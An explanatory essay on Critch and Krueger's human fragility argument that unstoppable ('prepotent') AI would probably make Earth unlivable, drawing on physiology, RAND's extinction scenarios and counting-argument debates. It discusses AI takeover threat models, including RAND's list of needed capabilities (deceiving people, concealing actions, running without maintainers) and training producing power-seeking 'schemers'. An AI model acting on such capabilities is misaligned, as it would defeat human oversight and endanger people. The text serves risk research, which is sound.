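# The human fragility argument: why prepotent AI is dangerous by default

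## Prepotent AI and the argument as Critch and Krueger state it

The human fragility argument holds that very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous by default because humans can live only within a narrow range of physical conditions. An AI technology that transformed the Earth, and that nobody could stop, would therefore probably leave the planet unlivable unless people had worked to make that technology safe. Critch and Krueger (2020) gave the argument its name and standard wording in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. At the time, Andrew Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley and David Krueger at the research institute Mila in Montreal. They wrote mainly for AI researchers who already had some interest in the subject. Most of their report describes twenty-nine directions for technical research, and the argument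 fills about two pages. They state in the preface that their main goal is not to show that AI is likely to cause human extinction.

Critch and Krueger use "existential safety" to mean preventing literal human extinction. They chose this narrow focus because extinction is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did most to popularise the phrase "existential risk", uses it more broadly for anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth, including futures in which people survive in deep suffering or permanent stagnation. According to *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, an October 2020 commentary on the report, Critch prefers to call such outcomes "societal-scale risks" so that people can work on them without first settling whether they are worse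 than extinction. The fragility argument is only about extinction, so it does not cover a future in which an AI technology keeps a few thousand people alive in misery, though that would be horrific.

Critch and Krueger also give a reason to look to technology rather than nature for the cause of a human extinction in the coming century. No natural event has caused human extinction in the past hundred centuries. Under Laplace's rule of succession, an event that has never occurred in *n* trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of occurring in the next one. Counting each century as a trial, the chance of natural extinction in the next hundred years is 1/102, or about 1%, which they treat as an upper bound.

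### Prepotence

In ordinary English "prepotent" means very powerful or predominant. Critch and Krueger give the word a technical sense. An AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat, at present the Earth, in a way that satisfies two clauses:

- **Impact.** The transformation would be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, the agricultural and industrial revolutions included.
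- **Unstoppability.** No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every one of them suddenly agreed that it should end. Changing the nature of the transformation does not count as stopping it.

The term "AI system" is equally broad. It covers any collection of automated decision-making units, whether they cooperate or compete, and whether one team or many built them.

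Because the test assumes unanimity, a technology that people could halt together is not prepotent, even if they fail to halt it because they quarrel or because too many of them profit from it. The rule about changing the nature of the impact, by contrast, broadens the definition. For example, an expanding network of machines would be prepotent if people could push it out of the forests and into the deserts but could not stop it expanding, even though they would still have some influence over what it does.

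A system needs little intelligence to meet the definition of prepotence. A potent virus breaks down its host's cells for material to copy itself, killing the host as a side effect. Critch and Krueger use this as an analogy for machines that replicate too fast for civilisation to intervene. If the host stands in for humanity, the virus satisfies both clauses of the definition, because it transforms the whole body and the body cannot stop it. A virus that the immune system clears within a week fails the second clause. A virus can satisfy both clauses by getting past one defence, without being cleverer than its host.

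An industry of automated factories might double in size every year until it had moved more earth and cleared more land than humans have in all of history. It would then satisfy the impact clause. But it would fail the unstoppability clause if people could idle the factories by cutting the power, even if no government would dare to do so. Such an industry might do terrible harm through human weakness or greed, but the fragility argument does not cover it.

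Critch and Krueger describe a harder case, in which idealistic people set up autonomous corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. These corporations outcompete human institutions, while others go into mining, oil drilling and forestry and supply them with raw materials. Eventually the corporations can sustain and expand an economy without any humans in it, and people no longer have anything to trade that the corporations need. Critch and Krueger write that this "could constitute prepotence" for the machine economy as a whole, even though no one designed the whole and no one is responsible for it. The "could" is needed because people who have lost the power to bargain may still have armies and access to the power stations, and so may still be able to stop the machine economy. It becomes prepotent only when force would fail as well, and Critch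 and Krueger do not explain how that would happen.

### Why the definition leaves out intelligence and goals

The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, had already introduced a related and better-known term, "transformative AI", which corresponds roughly to the impact clause alone. Every prepotent technology is transformative, but the reverse does not hold. The automated factories, for example, are transformative whether or not anyone can switch them off.

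"Superintelligence", unlike prepotence, describes a mind rather than an effect on the world. Bostrom defined it in 1998 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. CHAI's notice *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety"* (2020) describes prepotence as the weaker property and the one likely to come first. It is weaker in that it requires fewer abilities, but neither property implies the other. A mindless replicator might be prepotent, and a superintelligence confined to a computer that people can unplug would not be. It is less clear whether a superintelligence could really be confined this way. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* raises this doubt, and Bostrom himself argued that a superintelligence would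 probably be unstoppable.

Critch and Krueger think that prepotent AI is probably possible in principle, since they see no reason why a species produced by natural selection should mark the physical limit of control over an environment. They name three capabilities, any one of which might be enough to make an AI prepotent. Technological autonomy is the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals in original research and engineering. A system with that ability might build prepotent successors, or expand its own activities until people were as helpless before it as other animals are before human industry. Replication speed might let machines copy themselves, as a virus does, and consume the Earth's resources before anyone could intervene. Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources,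 suddenly or gradually. They cite the Holocaust as a precedent, because one man's words did much to bring it about at a time of geopolitical unrest.

None of the three requires a machine that has goals and pursues them rationally. Critch and Krueger deliberately avoided that assumption, which much earlier writing on the subject depends on. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the best-known example, Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that almost any final goal gives a system reason to gather resources and to preserve itself, since a system that no longer exists cannot achieve anything. The thesis has force only if AI systems behave something like rational agents. A virus does not behave that way, and a market of competing corporations may not either.

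Critch and Krueger don't assume that a prepotent AI is goal-directed, so their argument applies more widely. But without that assumption, they can't reason from the AI's goals to what it would do to the Earth. They therefore need another reason to think that an unstoppable transformation would go badly for people.

The worry is older than the term "prepotent AI". Critch and Krueger quote Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about using a "mechanical agency with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere". Wiener's phrase is close to the unstoppability clause. As a remedy, he proposed being quite sure that the purpose put into the machine is the one people really want, which assumes that the machine has a purpose.

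### Unsurvivable AI and the order of events

ARCHES calls an AI system unsurvivable if deploying it would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. Critch and Krueger count every such system as prepotent, and also call it "misaligned prepotent AI", or MPAI. Alignment usually means that a system acts in accordance with someone's values, but people disagree about values, and it is hard to say what alignment with the whole of humanity would be. Critch and Krueger therefore count a prepotent system as misaligned only if humanity cannot survive its effects. They leave open whether a system "brings about" unsurvivable conditions when it builds a second system that causes them.

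This usage is easy to misread. The sentence "misaligned prepotent AI causes extinction" is true by definition, so it implies nothing about how probable extinction is. A reader who takes "misaligned" in its everyday sense, as somewhat out of step with what people want, will think the sentence means that any flaw in a prepotent system's values is fatal, which Critch and Krueger do not claim. They do need to show that a prepotent system would likely be unsurvivable, and the fragility argument is their reason for thinking so.

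The three categories are nested, and a system can move from one to the next while in use. Critch and Krueger therefore say a deployment event occurs either when a new technology is released or when one already in use acquires the relevant property. In one of their examples, Group A runs an online system that develops machine-learning software but lacks a key cognitive ability. Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns of the algorithm, gains the missing ability from it and becomes prepotent, although neither group alone made a prepotent machine.

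If all three events happen, they happen in a fixed order, though two or more may fall at the same moment:

*T*(transformative) ≤ *T*(prepotent) ≤ *T*(unsurvivable)

After the first event, a vast change to the human habitat is coming, but people may still be able to stop or reverse it. After the second, they can no longer stop or reverse it, though they may still be able to steer it. After the third, they can no longer prevent their own extinction. The fragility argument concerns how likely the third event is, given that the second has happened.

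Critch and Krueger also describe "extinctive" AI, a category between prepotent and unsurvivable AI. In this case, humanity dies out even though it could have saved itself at every point. They set the case aside, partly because they think the fragility argument makes such intermediate categories less useful. If prepotent AI is unsurvivable by default, few systems will fall in between.

### The argument step by step

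Critch and Krueger give their reasoning in a few paragraphs and then condense it into a short thesis. Their reasoning, in order, is as follows.

1. Humans need highly specific physical conditions to survive, far more specific than the conditions in which machines can operate.
2. Hence "most potential future states of the Earth are unsurvivable to humanity."
3. Prepotent AI would, by definition, change the Earth on a global scale, and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change.
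4. Changes that are harmless at first may build up until one of the conditions for human life fails. Any single path to that result is unlikely, but there are many paths, so it is much more likely that some path or other leads there.
5. If nobody has made an effort to keep the Earth livable, nothing steers the change towards the few states in which humans survive.
6. Therefore a prepotent AI system deployed "absent any effort to render it safe to humanity" would probably bring about a state that humans cannot survive.

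Two further claims complete the thesis:

7. More and better coordinated effort to make such a system safe would lower the risk.
8. Without "a rigorous theory of global human safety", it is hard to tell how much risk a particular system presents, or how much of it additional effort would remove.

Step 5 is not stated as a premise in the original, but it is implicit in the phrase "an arbitrarily generated prepotent AI system" and in the comparison with a planet picked at random. The argument fails without it, because even if most states are deadly, design or luck could still steer the outcome towards a livable one. Step 3, by contrast, follows from the definition of prepotence, so an opponent can deny that such a technology will ever exist but not that it would have this effect.

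The conclusion applies only if someone deploys a prepotent technology and nobody has tried to make it safe. Critch and Krueger say the probability of extinction depends on the distribution from which the technology is drawn, which itself depends on human effort. Let *f*(*e*) be the probability that humanity cannot survive, given that someone deploys a prepotent technology after an amount *e* of coordinated safety effort. Step 6 is that *f*(0) is high, and claim 7 is that *f* falls as *e* grows. Claim 8 is the concession that nobody knows how steeply it falls. These claims could all be true if ordinary engineering care brought the risk close to zero, or if the risk stayed high until the whole research community had worked on the problem for decades. Critch and Krueger ask whether a lesser degree of care would be enough, but they decline to answer.

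Critch and Krueger mention two lines of research that bear on the argument. The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents implies that, if AI turned the whole world into a tightly coupled complex system, people should expect catastrophic failures by default. Studies of highly reliable organisations suggest, by contrast, that good management can keep hazardous systems free of incidents for decades. But a prepotent technology would have to stay safe indefinitely, since by definition nobody could withdraw it after a failure.

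The value of *f*(0) matters even if any real developer would make some effort, because in the cases to which Critch and Krueger apply the argument later in their report, the relevant effort could be close to zero even though everyone involved is conscientious. When Group A's system picks up Group B's algorithm, no one has made a coordinated effort to align the combined result, because no one planned it. When a team fails to recognise that its own system is prepotent, it may have worked hard on safety, but under false assumptions about what the system can do. The machine economy has no developer responsible for protecting people from its waste or its consumption of resources. The argument is strongest in these cases and a good deal weaker when applied to a single careful team that knows what it has built.

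### Earlier arguments and similar names

Critch and Krueger do not present their conclusion as new, and they credit four earlier works: Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Carl Shulman's 2010 paper, Murray Shanahan's book *The Technological Singularity* (2015) and Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). Yudkowsky and Shulman reach related conclusions through quite different arguments.

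Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of his chapter, also reasons from a small region in a very large space, but his space contains possible minds rather than possible states of the Earth. All humans occupy one tiny circle on his map, and two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He concludes from the size of the space that people may not assume an AI will think as they do, but he does not infer that an AI picked at random would probably kill everyone. He observes instead that a civil engineer doesn't need to predict whether an arbitrary structure will carry a thirty-ton vehicle, only to design one bridge that will. He stresses the danger that researchers will mistakenly believe they have built a friendly machine. He writes that not knowing how to build one is not deadly in itself, provided they are aware that they don't know.

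Yudkowsky also warns, in a passage reproduced in LessWrong Wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy*, against inferring what a machine will do from what it could do without asking about its motives. One of his examples is the inference that an AI able to wipe out humanity would decide to do so. Critch and Krueger do not commit this fallacy in its plain form, because their definition already stipulates that the transformation takes place. They still need something to determine its direction, though, and they rely on the proportion of states that are deadly rather than on motive, as Yudkowsky would.

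Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, is further from Critch and Krueger's argument. He asks when an AI that is indifferent to humans would start a conflict with them, and compares what it could expect from cooperation, successful aggression and failed aggression. An AI that could not be confident of winning would have less reason to fight, so he suggests building systems whose demands people could easily satisfy. His argument depends on reasoning about an agent's choices, which Critch and Krueger wanted to avoid, and does not involve human needs such as oxygen and drinking water.

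The human fragility argument can be confused with two similarly named ideas. Yudkowsky's "fragility of value" is the thesis that a future which lost even part of what humans care about might be worth almost nothing, even if it were full of living people. Swoboda and colleagues use "human frailty" to mean human failings and limitations, such as bias, forgetfulness, recklessness and selfishness, and the argument they reconstruct under that name concludes that there is little need to devote significant resources to AI takeover scenarios. The Future of Life Institute mixed up the terms in the notes to its 2020 podcast with Critch, where it headed the segment on the fragility argument "Human frailty".

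## How narrow the conditions for human survival are

The fragility argument starts from what the human body needs to survive. Critch and Krueger list oxygen, liquid water, air and water free of noxious compounds, complex food that people can digest, and tolerable levels of radiation, air pressure and temperature. They write that a significant change in any one of these would be unsurvivable, but they don't give figures for how large a change counts as significant. Physiologists have measured some of the limits, and the margins differ considerably between conditions.

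### What the body can bear

Air contains about 21% oxygen at any altitude where people live, but air pressure falls with height, so each breath delivers less of it. Burtscher, Amaru and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal for defining the severity of environmental hypoxia*, put the limit for long-term acclimatisation at about 5,500 metres. At sea level the equivalent is air with 10.2% oxygen. They offer these figures as reference points for healthy adults, not as sharp biological boundaries. The body gets this far by breathing harder, and the standard equation for oxygen pressure in the lungs shows why that works:

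*P* = *F* × (*B* − 47) − *C*/*R*

Here *F* is the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air, *B* the air pressure, 47 the pressure of water vapour in the lungs, *C* the pressure of carbon dioxide in the blood, and *R* the ratio of carbon dioxide breathed out to oxygen taken up. All pressures are in millimetres of mercury. Breathing harder lowers *C*, which raises the oxygen pressure in the lungs. At 5,500 metres, this raises the estimated oxygen pressure in arterial blood from 17 to about 37, compared with 95 at sea level. Below about 35, it is doubtful that a person could survive for long.

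People live close to this limit in La Rinconada, a gold-mining city in Peru above 5,100 metres. According to *Performance in the Six-Minute Walking Test Does Not Discriminate Excessive Erythrocytosis Patients*, oxygen pressure there can be as low as half the sea-level value, and 44% of residents have an excess of red blood cells.

The atmosphere would thus have to lose about half its oxygen before the coasts became uninhabitable, though a smaller loss would make the highlands uninhabitable. If the share of oxygen in the air fell to 16%, people at sea level would get about as much oxygen as people now get at 2,000 metres. In La Rinconada, the oxygen pressure would drop from about 50% of today's sea-level value to about 38%, well below the limit for habitation.

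The margin for heat is much narrower. Climate scientists usually express it as a wet-bulb temperature, the temperature to which evaporation can cool the air. As it rises towards skin temperature, sweating stops removing heat. Sherwood and Huber proposed the most-cited limit, six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* (Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues, 2023) found that this limit is too high, above all in dry heat, where people cannot sweat fast enough. The paper modelled how long a resting woman in the shade would take to reach a core temperature of 43 °C, which is almost always fatal. The six-hour limit was between 25.8 and 34.1 °C wet-bulb for young adults, depending on humidity, and between 21.9 and 33.7 °C for those over 65. At 10% humidity, the limit for an older adult is an air temperature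 of 46.4 °C, whereas the 35 °C wet-bulb rule implies that she could survive more than 60 °C.

Rizk's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance* describes a University of Ottawa experiment in which twelve volunteers spent up to nine hours at 42 °C and 57% humidity. Their core temperatures kept climbing, and many could not finish. *How does the body respond to dangerous heat?*, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports the researchers' estimate that the body can tolerate a wet-bulb temperature of at most 26 to 31 °C. Above that limit, the body can no longer control its temperature, but death follows only if the exposure lasts long enough.

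### What machines can bear

Critch and Krueger contrast these limits with the conditions in which machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. AI computing hardware is more delicate than a space probe, but it also tolerates a good deal. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) describes a test of one of Google's AI chips in a proton beam, which imitated the radiation of a low orbit. A shielded chip in that orbit would absorb about 150 rad a year. The memory began to show irregularities after 2,000 rad, or about thirteen years' worth. The rest of the chip still worked at 15,000 rad, the equivalent of a century in orbit.

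However, machines also need certain conditions to work. Radiation in orbit corrupts stored data and wears out components, and *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends several layers of protection for hardware that nobody can reach to repair, including error correction, duplicated computation and regularly saving progress. On Earth, data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, all of which people still supply. A lasting machine economy would have to keep the planet fit for its equipment, which rules out some of the conditions that would kill humans, but it would have no such reason to keep the air breathable or the soil fertile. Humans and machines therefore differ more in their need for oxygen and food than in the temperatures they can tolerate.

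### From a dead body to a dead species

All these figures describe what happens to an unprotected person. The claim that such conditions would bring down civilisation goes further, and the claim that they would end the species goes further still. Only the last claim is the premise of the fragility argument, and the physiology does not establish it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also distinguish extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and both from a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Populations live far apart and in different circumstances, so some might adapt even after an unprecedented global disaster. Anyone who argues that humanity would go extinct must therefore explain why intervention, biological survival, adaptation and the preservation of some refuge would all fail.

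Dispersal can protect people when a change affects some places more than others, as heat does. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* reviews the climate projections. In Sherwood and Huber's simulation, the world had to warm by 5 to 7 °C before any place reached a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C every year. Later models put the threshold at 3 to 4 °C for parts of the Persian Gulf and South Asia. Even then, most of the planet's surface would stay below the limit, and people could leave the regions that crossed it. Many people already live in marginal places. *Where do you live and what do you do?* gives an estimate of 81.6 million living at 2,500 metres or higher. But a refuge from one danger may be exposed to another. High ground is cooler, but it would be the first to become uninhabitable if oxygen declined, so a transformation that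 raised temperatures and reduced oxygen could eliminate refuges that either change alone would have left.

Technology widens the range further. The heat limits apply to people without artificial cooling, and Critch and Krueger themselves note that humans visit the sea floor and space with the help of machines. But those visits rely on supplies from elsewhere. A sealed settlement meant to last generations would need its own power, spare parts and food, which would require a fair amount of surviving industry. It could last only if the prepotent technology did not disrupt that industry. The possibility of shelter is therefore a good objection to the claim that a hostile Earth would kill everyone at once, but a weaker one if the change is permanent.

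According to *Extinction of the human species*, some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans had they happened today. Humans are a young species, and they have survived partly because they arrived after these events. Their survival is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for an objection that Critch and Krueger anticipate, which is that the conditions for human life must be easy to maintain because they have held for as long as humans have existed.

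### RAND's attempt to find an extinction scenario

The most direct study of whether AI could overcome human numbers and adaptability came from RAND, an American research organisation. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and his colleagues Lathrop and Moon started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they counted only the death of the whole species as extinction, and that they asked whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

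Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all the nuclear warheads in the world, of which there are more than 12,000, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The explosions could not raise as much ash as the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

The team took pandemics more seriously. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill 99.99995% of eight billion people to leave only 4,000. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to reach them by other means. The researchers could not determine whether the scenario presents a likely extinction risk, but they say they "cannot rule out the possibility"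 (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

Their third scenario was deliberate interference with the climate. An AI that only accelerated ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people would move, to the poles if necessary. But far more potent warming gases exist, and enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. Vermeer and his colleagues call this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although they found it unclear what AI would contribute.

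In their analysis an AI would need four things to succeed in any of the three scenarios:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and concealing what it does;
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

An AI that lacked even one of them would fail, but Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He writes that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident".

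The full study is less reassuring about survivors than the headline numbers. It notes that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a small remaining population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. If one person in ten thousand survived, a city of a million would have about a hundred people left, who would have to find food and each other.

The Existential Risk Observatory's reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI should confine itself to three familiar methods. Its main argument is that an AI could first take control as conquerors usually do, without killing everyone, and then cause extinction later, "by any means and over any timespan". In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million.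 A reader objected that losing control does not make nuclear weapons any more capable of killing everyone. Another commenter answered that a ruler can set one part of a population against the rest and has no need to hurry.

The Rotterdam comparison shows that forcing a surrender may take little killing, but not that extinction would follow. Most of the Dutch survived the occupation. According to the reply, an AI in control could also cause extinction "if desired", but this still relies on intent, which Critch and Krueger try not to do.

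### How much of RAND's result carries over

Vermeer's team imagined an AI trying to kill everyone while people watched, hid and fought back. Critch and Krueger describe a transformation that people cannot stop and that kills them as a side effect. Some of the obstacles in the RAND study are forms of human resistance: inspectors who might notice, officials whom the AI must deceive, and technicians who might stop work. A prepotent technology has, by definition, already overcome these. Other obstacles are physical, such as the number of warheads and the distance between communities, and they remain even if humans are powerless.

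Vermeer's remark about accidents is a weaker objection to the argument from side effects in the climate scenario than in the pandemic scenario. He and his colleagues say the climate scenario requires intent because the work "would require hiding actions from human observers". If observers could not intervene, a machine industry would have nothing to hide and could release the same gases as waste. An outbreak, however, can miss isolated groups, and someone would then have to seek them out deliberately. RAND's evidence thus supports the claim that humans are vulnerable to lasting changes in conditions everyone shares, such as the planet's temperature or the composition of its air. It counts against the idea that a single burst of destruction, however large, would easily kill off the species.

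The climate result carries more weight because the researchers began by expecting to find no such case. It shows that at least one unlivable state of the Earth is physically reachable, but not that most states are unlivable. The three scenarios can't be used to estimate the proportion either, because RAND chose ones that people commonly regard as existential threats.

The evidence weakens Critch and Krueger's supporting claim that the past century has made clear that human-driven changes could destroy the species as a side effect. RAND concluded that ordinary climate change could not, and even a nuclear war that used every warhead would probably leave survivors. The premise therefore requires changes larger or longer-lasting than those. Critch and Krueger do suppose that harmless changes might compound over time, whereas a nuclear war ends when the warheads run out. But a process that people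 cannot stop may still stop by itself. For example, an expanding machine industry might run short of some material and level off while the air was still breathable, and the definition of prepotence leaves open whether it would.

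## From most possible states to a likely outcome

Even if most possible states of the Earth would kill everyone, a prepotent technology might still be unlikely to produce one of them. Most positions of a steering wheel would put a car in the ditch, yet most cars stay on the road because someone is steering. Critch and Krueger give two reasons to expect a worse outcome from an unstoppable transformation. They compare its result to an arbitrarily generated planet, and they argue that many individually unlikely routes to extinction together make extinction likely.

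The claim about planets is easy to accept, since human needs have no influence on how planets form, and every other planet in the solar system would quickly kill an unprotected person. But nobody has a comparable sample of prepotent technologies, and people, who have those needs, will help build the first one. For the comparison to hold, Critch and Krueger need to show that human needs would influence the technology's effects as little as they influence how planets form.

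### Adding up unlikely pathways

Simple arithmetic shows how far the claim about many routes can go. Suppose that human survival depends on *n* conditions, and that a transformation has the same probability *p* of violating each one, independently of the others. The probability that it violates at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this to twenty conditions. The figures are invented and serve only as an illustration.

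| Chance of violating each condition | Total if the risks are independent | Total if all conditions fail together or not at all | Total if no two conditions ever fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 5% | 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 1% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |

If the risks are independent, extinction becomes more likely than not once the risk to each of the twenty conditions passes about 3.4%. With only the seven conditions that Critch and Krueger list, the threshold is about 9.4%. They say any particular pathway is unlikely but not how unlikely, and the conclusion depends on that probability.

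Needing twenty conditions is no more dangerous than needing one if they all fail together. In practice the risks would probably be partly correlated. An industry that cleared the world's vegetation would destroy several necessities at once, and a designer careful enough to protect the air would probably protect the water too. Listing more ways for a condition to fail doesn't raise the total risk either, unless the list reveals a danger people had overlooked. For example, splitting a 5% risk of poisoned air into ten smaller risks from ten different poisons doesn't make the air more likely to be poisoned.

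Risks also build up over time. If a process has a 1% chance per decade of making the Earth unlivable and nobody can correct it, the cumulative risk reaches 50% after about 690 years and 63% after 1,000. These figures assume that the risk never falls. If it halved every decade, perhaps because an expanding industry was running short of materials, the total would stay below 2% forever. People who could not stop the process might still be able to steer it, which the definition of prepotence allows, and could then reduce the risk whenever they noticed a problem.

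### What "most" means

There are infinitely many possible states of the Earth, so "most" has no meaning without a measure, a rule for how much weight each set of states gets. For example, if an imaginary gas could have any concentration from 100 to 1,000,000 parts per million and people could survive up to 10,000, about 1% of the range would be survivable on a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase takes up the same space. The range covers four such increases and people could survive the first two, so 50% of it would be survivable.

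Someone who knew nothing else about the gas might use the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no known reason to favour any of them. But the principle gives no answer until someone chooses a scale. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if you pick two random endpoints on the circumference, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random from inside the circle.

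The number of conditions still gives Critch and Krueger's premise some support. Suppose that half the range of each condition is survivable, as with the gas on a logarithmic scale, and that the conditions vary independently. Only one in 128 combinations of the seven conditions would then be survivable. With twenty conditions, the figure is about one in a million. Survivable states are therefore rare even on some generous measures, though not on one that puts most of its weight near today's conditions. The dispute is over whether a prepotent technology would keep the Earth near those conditions.

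In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack a similar argument about the goals of trained AI systems rather than states of the Earth. They respond to the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, who discussed whether training might produce "schemers", systems that behave well for now in order to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still do well in training, whereas other systems need fairly specific goals. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, which might seem to make a schemer more likely.

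Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about ordinary neural networks. In their example, researchers trained a network on 992 four-digit addition problems out of a possible 100 million. Of all the functions that answer those 992 correctly, the share that also gets more than half of new problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Yet networks trained this way generalise to new problems. Networks that fail to generalise do exist, and other researchers have produced them by deliberately rewarding bad answers on new data. But normal training doesn't select functions in proportion to how many there are of each kind.

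Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference altogether, but they also discuss a narrower version from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply it only to variables that explain other variables. On his view, the principle would apply to the designs and circumstances that produce states of the Earth, rather than directly to the states, which are effects. Nobody knows what proportion of those designs and circumstances are deadly.

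A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* replied that the choice of measure hardly matters, because friendly goals are rare on almost any measure unless someone builds very specific information into it. The post's author answered with an analogy from biology. Only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but a selection process can easily favour legs.

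In both examples, however, something favours the rare result. Training rewards correct answers, and legs help an animal find food and escape predators. If nobody has tried to keep the Earth livable, it is unclear what would favour human survival in the same way. Belrose and Pope are right that counting possible states proves little by itself, but their evidence comes from a process that people set up to produce the result they wanted.

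### Starting from a livable Earth

A prepotent technology would start from an Earth where every condition for human life holds, and from machines that people had mostly designed to be useful, which is in humanity's favour. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments about AI with those of creationists, who argue that chance could not have found working proteins or body shapes because hardly any of the possible ones would function. Evolution similarly starts from organisms that already work and changes them, rather than picking at random from all possible organisms.

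The definition of prepotence strengthens this objection. It requires a transformation at least as significant as the one humanity has already caused, and the human population grew to eight billion during that one. So a change of that size is not necessarily lethal. But the people who cleared the forests and built the factories needed to breathe and eat, and they could change course when they discovered a danger. For example, Critch and Krueger note that scientists discovered in 1973 that CFCs, a group of industrial chemicals, damage the ozone layer, and that by 1987 governments had signed a treaty banning their production. Humanity could not count on changing course in this way with a technology it was unable to stop.

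Without correction, a good starting point may only delay a deadly outcome. Suppose a condition moves one unit up or down at random each year and starts ten units from a deadly value in either direction. It will reach one of those values after 100 years on average, and is certain to reach one eventually. Natural feedbacks that pull conditions back towards the middle would lengthen that time, perhaps enormously, unless the transformation overwhelmed them.

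Critch and Krueger's conclusion is about a system deployed without any safety effort. They don't claim that real technologies would be random draws, because the odds depend on that effort. Hardly any real project makes literally no safety effort, since developers would fix a system that poisoned their own staff.

If "by default" means "with no safety effort at all", the argument covers few deliberate projects. If it means "with the effort that developers usually make", the argument needs evidence of how quickly effort reduces the risk. In the example of twenty conditions, the result also depends on whether the effort covers every condition. Reducing each condition's chance of failing from 5% to 0.1% would lower the chance that at least one fails from 64% to 2%. But if developers did this for nineteen conditions and overlooked the last, which had a 50% chance of failing, the total would still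 be 51%.

### What happens to whatever an objective leaves out

A machine that pursues a goal may endanger an overlooked condition more than a random process would. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who gives an objective to a powerful robot. The person wants more of each of the world's *L* attributes, but resources are too limited for all of them to be high at once. The robot's objective includes only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*.

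Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's efforts settle on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes, and get a better score, so the state would not be final. In this model, a robot whose objective omits oxygen always ends by driving the oxygen level down, whereas a random process might raise it, lower it or leave it alone.

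They also prove that the person's utility can fall below any level. This requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either physically impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) objects that the harm depends on how low that minimum is. In one of his examples, the value of the world is the sum of happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to combinations where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. A machine that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. The world's value falls from 6 to 4.25 if it started with three units of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with two of each, because there was less beauty to lose.

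The minimum offers little protection for human survival, since the lowest possible amount of oxygen, food or fresh water is zero. Neth also objects that the second theorem excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. That objection matters less here, because humans could go extinct without unlimited harm if just one vital attribute fell too low.

A more serious limitation of the model is that all the attributes compete for the same resources, so lowering any one of them always frees something the robot can use. A real machine industry could use more land and water, but it might gain nothing by removing oxygen from the air, and then it would have no reason to spend energy on it. Temperature doesn't fit the model well either, because people need a moderate amount of heat, not as much as possible.

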